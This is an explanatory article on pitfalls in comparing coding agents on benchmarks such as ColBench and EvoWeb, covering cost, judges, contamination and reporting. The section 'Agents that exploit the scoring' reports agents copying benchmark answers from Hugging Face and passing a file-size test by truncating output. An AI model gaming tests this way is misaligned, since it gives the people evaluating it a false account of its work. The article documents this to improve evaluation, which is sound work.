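| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.512 | $0.12 |

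Two agents given the same number of attempts can cost very different amounts. Kimi K3 scored within 0.010 of Claude Fable 5 for 29% of the cost. For the price of one application from Claude Fable 5, a customer could order three from Kimi K3, or 120 from DeepSeek V4-Flash, and keep the best. The extra applications help only if the customer can tell which one is best.

Prices per token differ so much between models that a higher cost doesn't necessarily mean an agent did more work. Claude Fable 5 cost the most but used the fewest steps, and it produced less than half as much text as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reporting both cost and token counts makes sense because token counts stay the same when prices change.

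### The rest of the test setup

The simulated user and the judge are also part of the test conditions. ColBench's repository allows, with a warning, the use of smaller models to simulate users, with about a tenth as many parameters as the standard ones. An agent tested with a smaller simulated user shouldn't appear in the same table as one tested with the standard user.

In FronTalk, GPT-4o's usability win rate against the reference websites was 45.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 61.0% with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, so the two judges disagreed on whether GPT-4o's websites were better than the references. Agents should therefore be compared using the same judge. For scores based on screenshots, the browser, window size and installed fonts should also be the same, because each can change how a page looks. EvoWeb starts a fresh browser session for every test so that saved data can't affect the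 next one.

The language of the requests can also affect a comparison. When Nukrai and colleagues translated EvoWeb's requests, GLM-5.2's Grade fell from 0.552 in English to 0.445 in German but rose to 0.602 in Hebrew. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed within 0.03 of its English Grade in every language. The two models were almost level in Hebrew but far apart in German. These results have no error margins, and some of the smaller differences may be noise.

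Two researchers who test a model under the same name may be testing different models. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice. Services that resell access to many companies' models may also supply compressed versions, which can behave differently. The test date and provider are therefore needed, along with the name, to identify which model was tested.

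### Did an 8B model really match GPT-4o?

On ColBench's backend tasks, the trained Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o each had a success rate of 40.4%. Without pairing the results by task, the margin of error on the difference is 4.3 points, so the smaller model could be somewhat better or worse than GPT-4o.

The larger problem is that only one of the two agents was trained under conditions like the test's. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the tasks and simulated the user in both the small model's training and the test. The small model could therefore have learned which details the task writer tends to omit, which questions this user answers well, and how to submit a function. The first two may help little with another user or another kind of task.

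The result is more informative about the training method because the competing methods started from the same Llama model and used the same dialogues. SWEET-RL's success rate fell from 40.4% to 31.2% when the critic couldn't read the reference solution, which supports the main idea behind the method. When Zhou and colleagues trained the larger Llama-3.1-70B on the same data, its success rate rose from 35.0% to 41.8% with Multi-Turn DPO and to 45.6% with SWEET-RL. That 3.8-point advantage is only about 1.7 standard errors when calculated without pairing, but it is in the same direction as the small model's. The advantage depends on having enough data, since SWEET-RL did worse than Multi-Turn DPO with 3,000 dialogues.

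None of this shows that the small model is as capable as GPT-4o in general. A stronger test would use a different task writer and a different simulated user, and would also train GPT-4o on the same dialogues. Kong and colleagues tested their own trained model with other simulated users and its scores held up, which is encouraging. But all of those users were helpful, and the tasks still came from ColBench.

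The same question arises with WebCoder, in a comparison that uses newer models. Dou and colleagues gave every agent the same harness, tools, prompts and time, but only WebCoder had trained in that environment. Its improvement over its starting model also depended on the kind of project. The percentage of requests met rose from 57.2% to 70.0% on projects that began with a written description and from 51.7% to 58.9% on those that began with a screenshot. On projects that began with existing code, it stayed at 89.1%. WebCoder therefore improved only on the two kinds of project it had trained on, though the third also left less room for improvement.

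On Vision2Web, another frontend benchmark, training raised the average score from 41.1 to 62.4 and the share of projects that ran at all from 48.5% to 80.3%. Projects that don't run score zero, so the average among working projects fell from about 85 points to 78. The starting model may have completed mainly the easier projects, so the drop doesn't mean training made the websites worse. But much of the overall gain seems to come from delivering a working project within the time limit, which practice in the same harness would improve. Two people worked on both WebCoder and Vision2Web, so a test by an unconnected group would be valuable.

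### Exposure to the test material

A model can also get an advantage if the test was in its ordinary training data. ColBench's frontend pages come from WebSight, which has been public since 2024. Any company that trains a model to turn designs into code could have trained on it, including the pages ColBench reserves for testing. The backend test file is also available for download. There is no direct evidence that a model has memorized ColBench's answers, but a high score from a recent model is harder to interpret than a high score was in March 2025.

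Keeping the training and test sets separate doesn't fully solve this. ColBench's two sets share no WebSight entries, but the same process produced all the entries, so a model trained on the training set has seen many pages like those in the test set.

A model may also have an advantage on a benchmark that it helped to write. Claude Fable 5 wrote EvoWeb's follow-up requests and tests, which other models and people then checked, and it later ranked first. Its requests may describe features in a way that is especially easy for it to follow. Nukrai and colleagues showed that the ranking hardly depends on the judge, but replacing the judge can't reveal an advantage that comes from the requests. A second set of requests written by another company's model would test for this advantage.

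One way to test whether an agent has memorized a task's code is to change the code without changing what it does. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) compares 20 runs on each original task with one run on each of 20 variants of that task. If an agent does worse on the variants, it may have relied on memory, but the unfamiliar code could also have confused it.

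### Agents that exploit the scoring

Some agents find the answer during the test. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of four benchmarks, which covered scientific programming, reproducing research, web search and customer service. They found agents that looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and copied the correct answer instead of solving the task. Checking only the final answers wouldn't have revealed this. They also found that one harness had leaked test data to its agent, and they discarded those results.

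In coding benchmarks, an agent can pass a test without doing what the user asked. For example, one solution in Yao and colleagues' audit passed a file-size test by cutting off part of the compressed file. An agent trained on such a test would learn to repeat the trick, so its score could rise while its work got worse.

Scores based on screenshots allow a different shortcut. An agent that has a picture of the target page could use it as the whole website and get a nearly perfect similarity score, even though none of the buttons would work. WebCoder's instructions for reproducing screenshots forbid this. In ColBench, the agent can't do it because it never sees the reference page.

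Blocking internet access stops an agent from looking up answers, but it may also block documentation that a real developer would use. Blocking only the sites that host the benchmark is a reasonable compromise, provided someone also checks the logs for answers the agent found elsewhere.

### What a report should state

For others to compare its numbers with their own, a report on a coding agent should give:

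- the exact model, provider, reasoning setting and test date, along with any training on similar tasks
- the harness and its tools, the limits on turns, steps, tokens and time, and the average cost per task
- the models and prompts behind the simulated user and the judge, and the browser settings for web pages
- the number of tasks and of runs per task, with error margins that say whether they cover tasks, runs or both
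- the scoring formula, including how it treats ties, crashes and unfinished work
- the result of every run on every task, so that others can make paired comparisons
- whether the test material was public, whether the agent could reach it online, and whether anyone checked the logs for shortcuts
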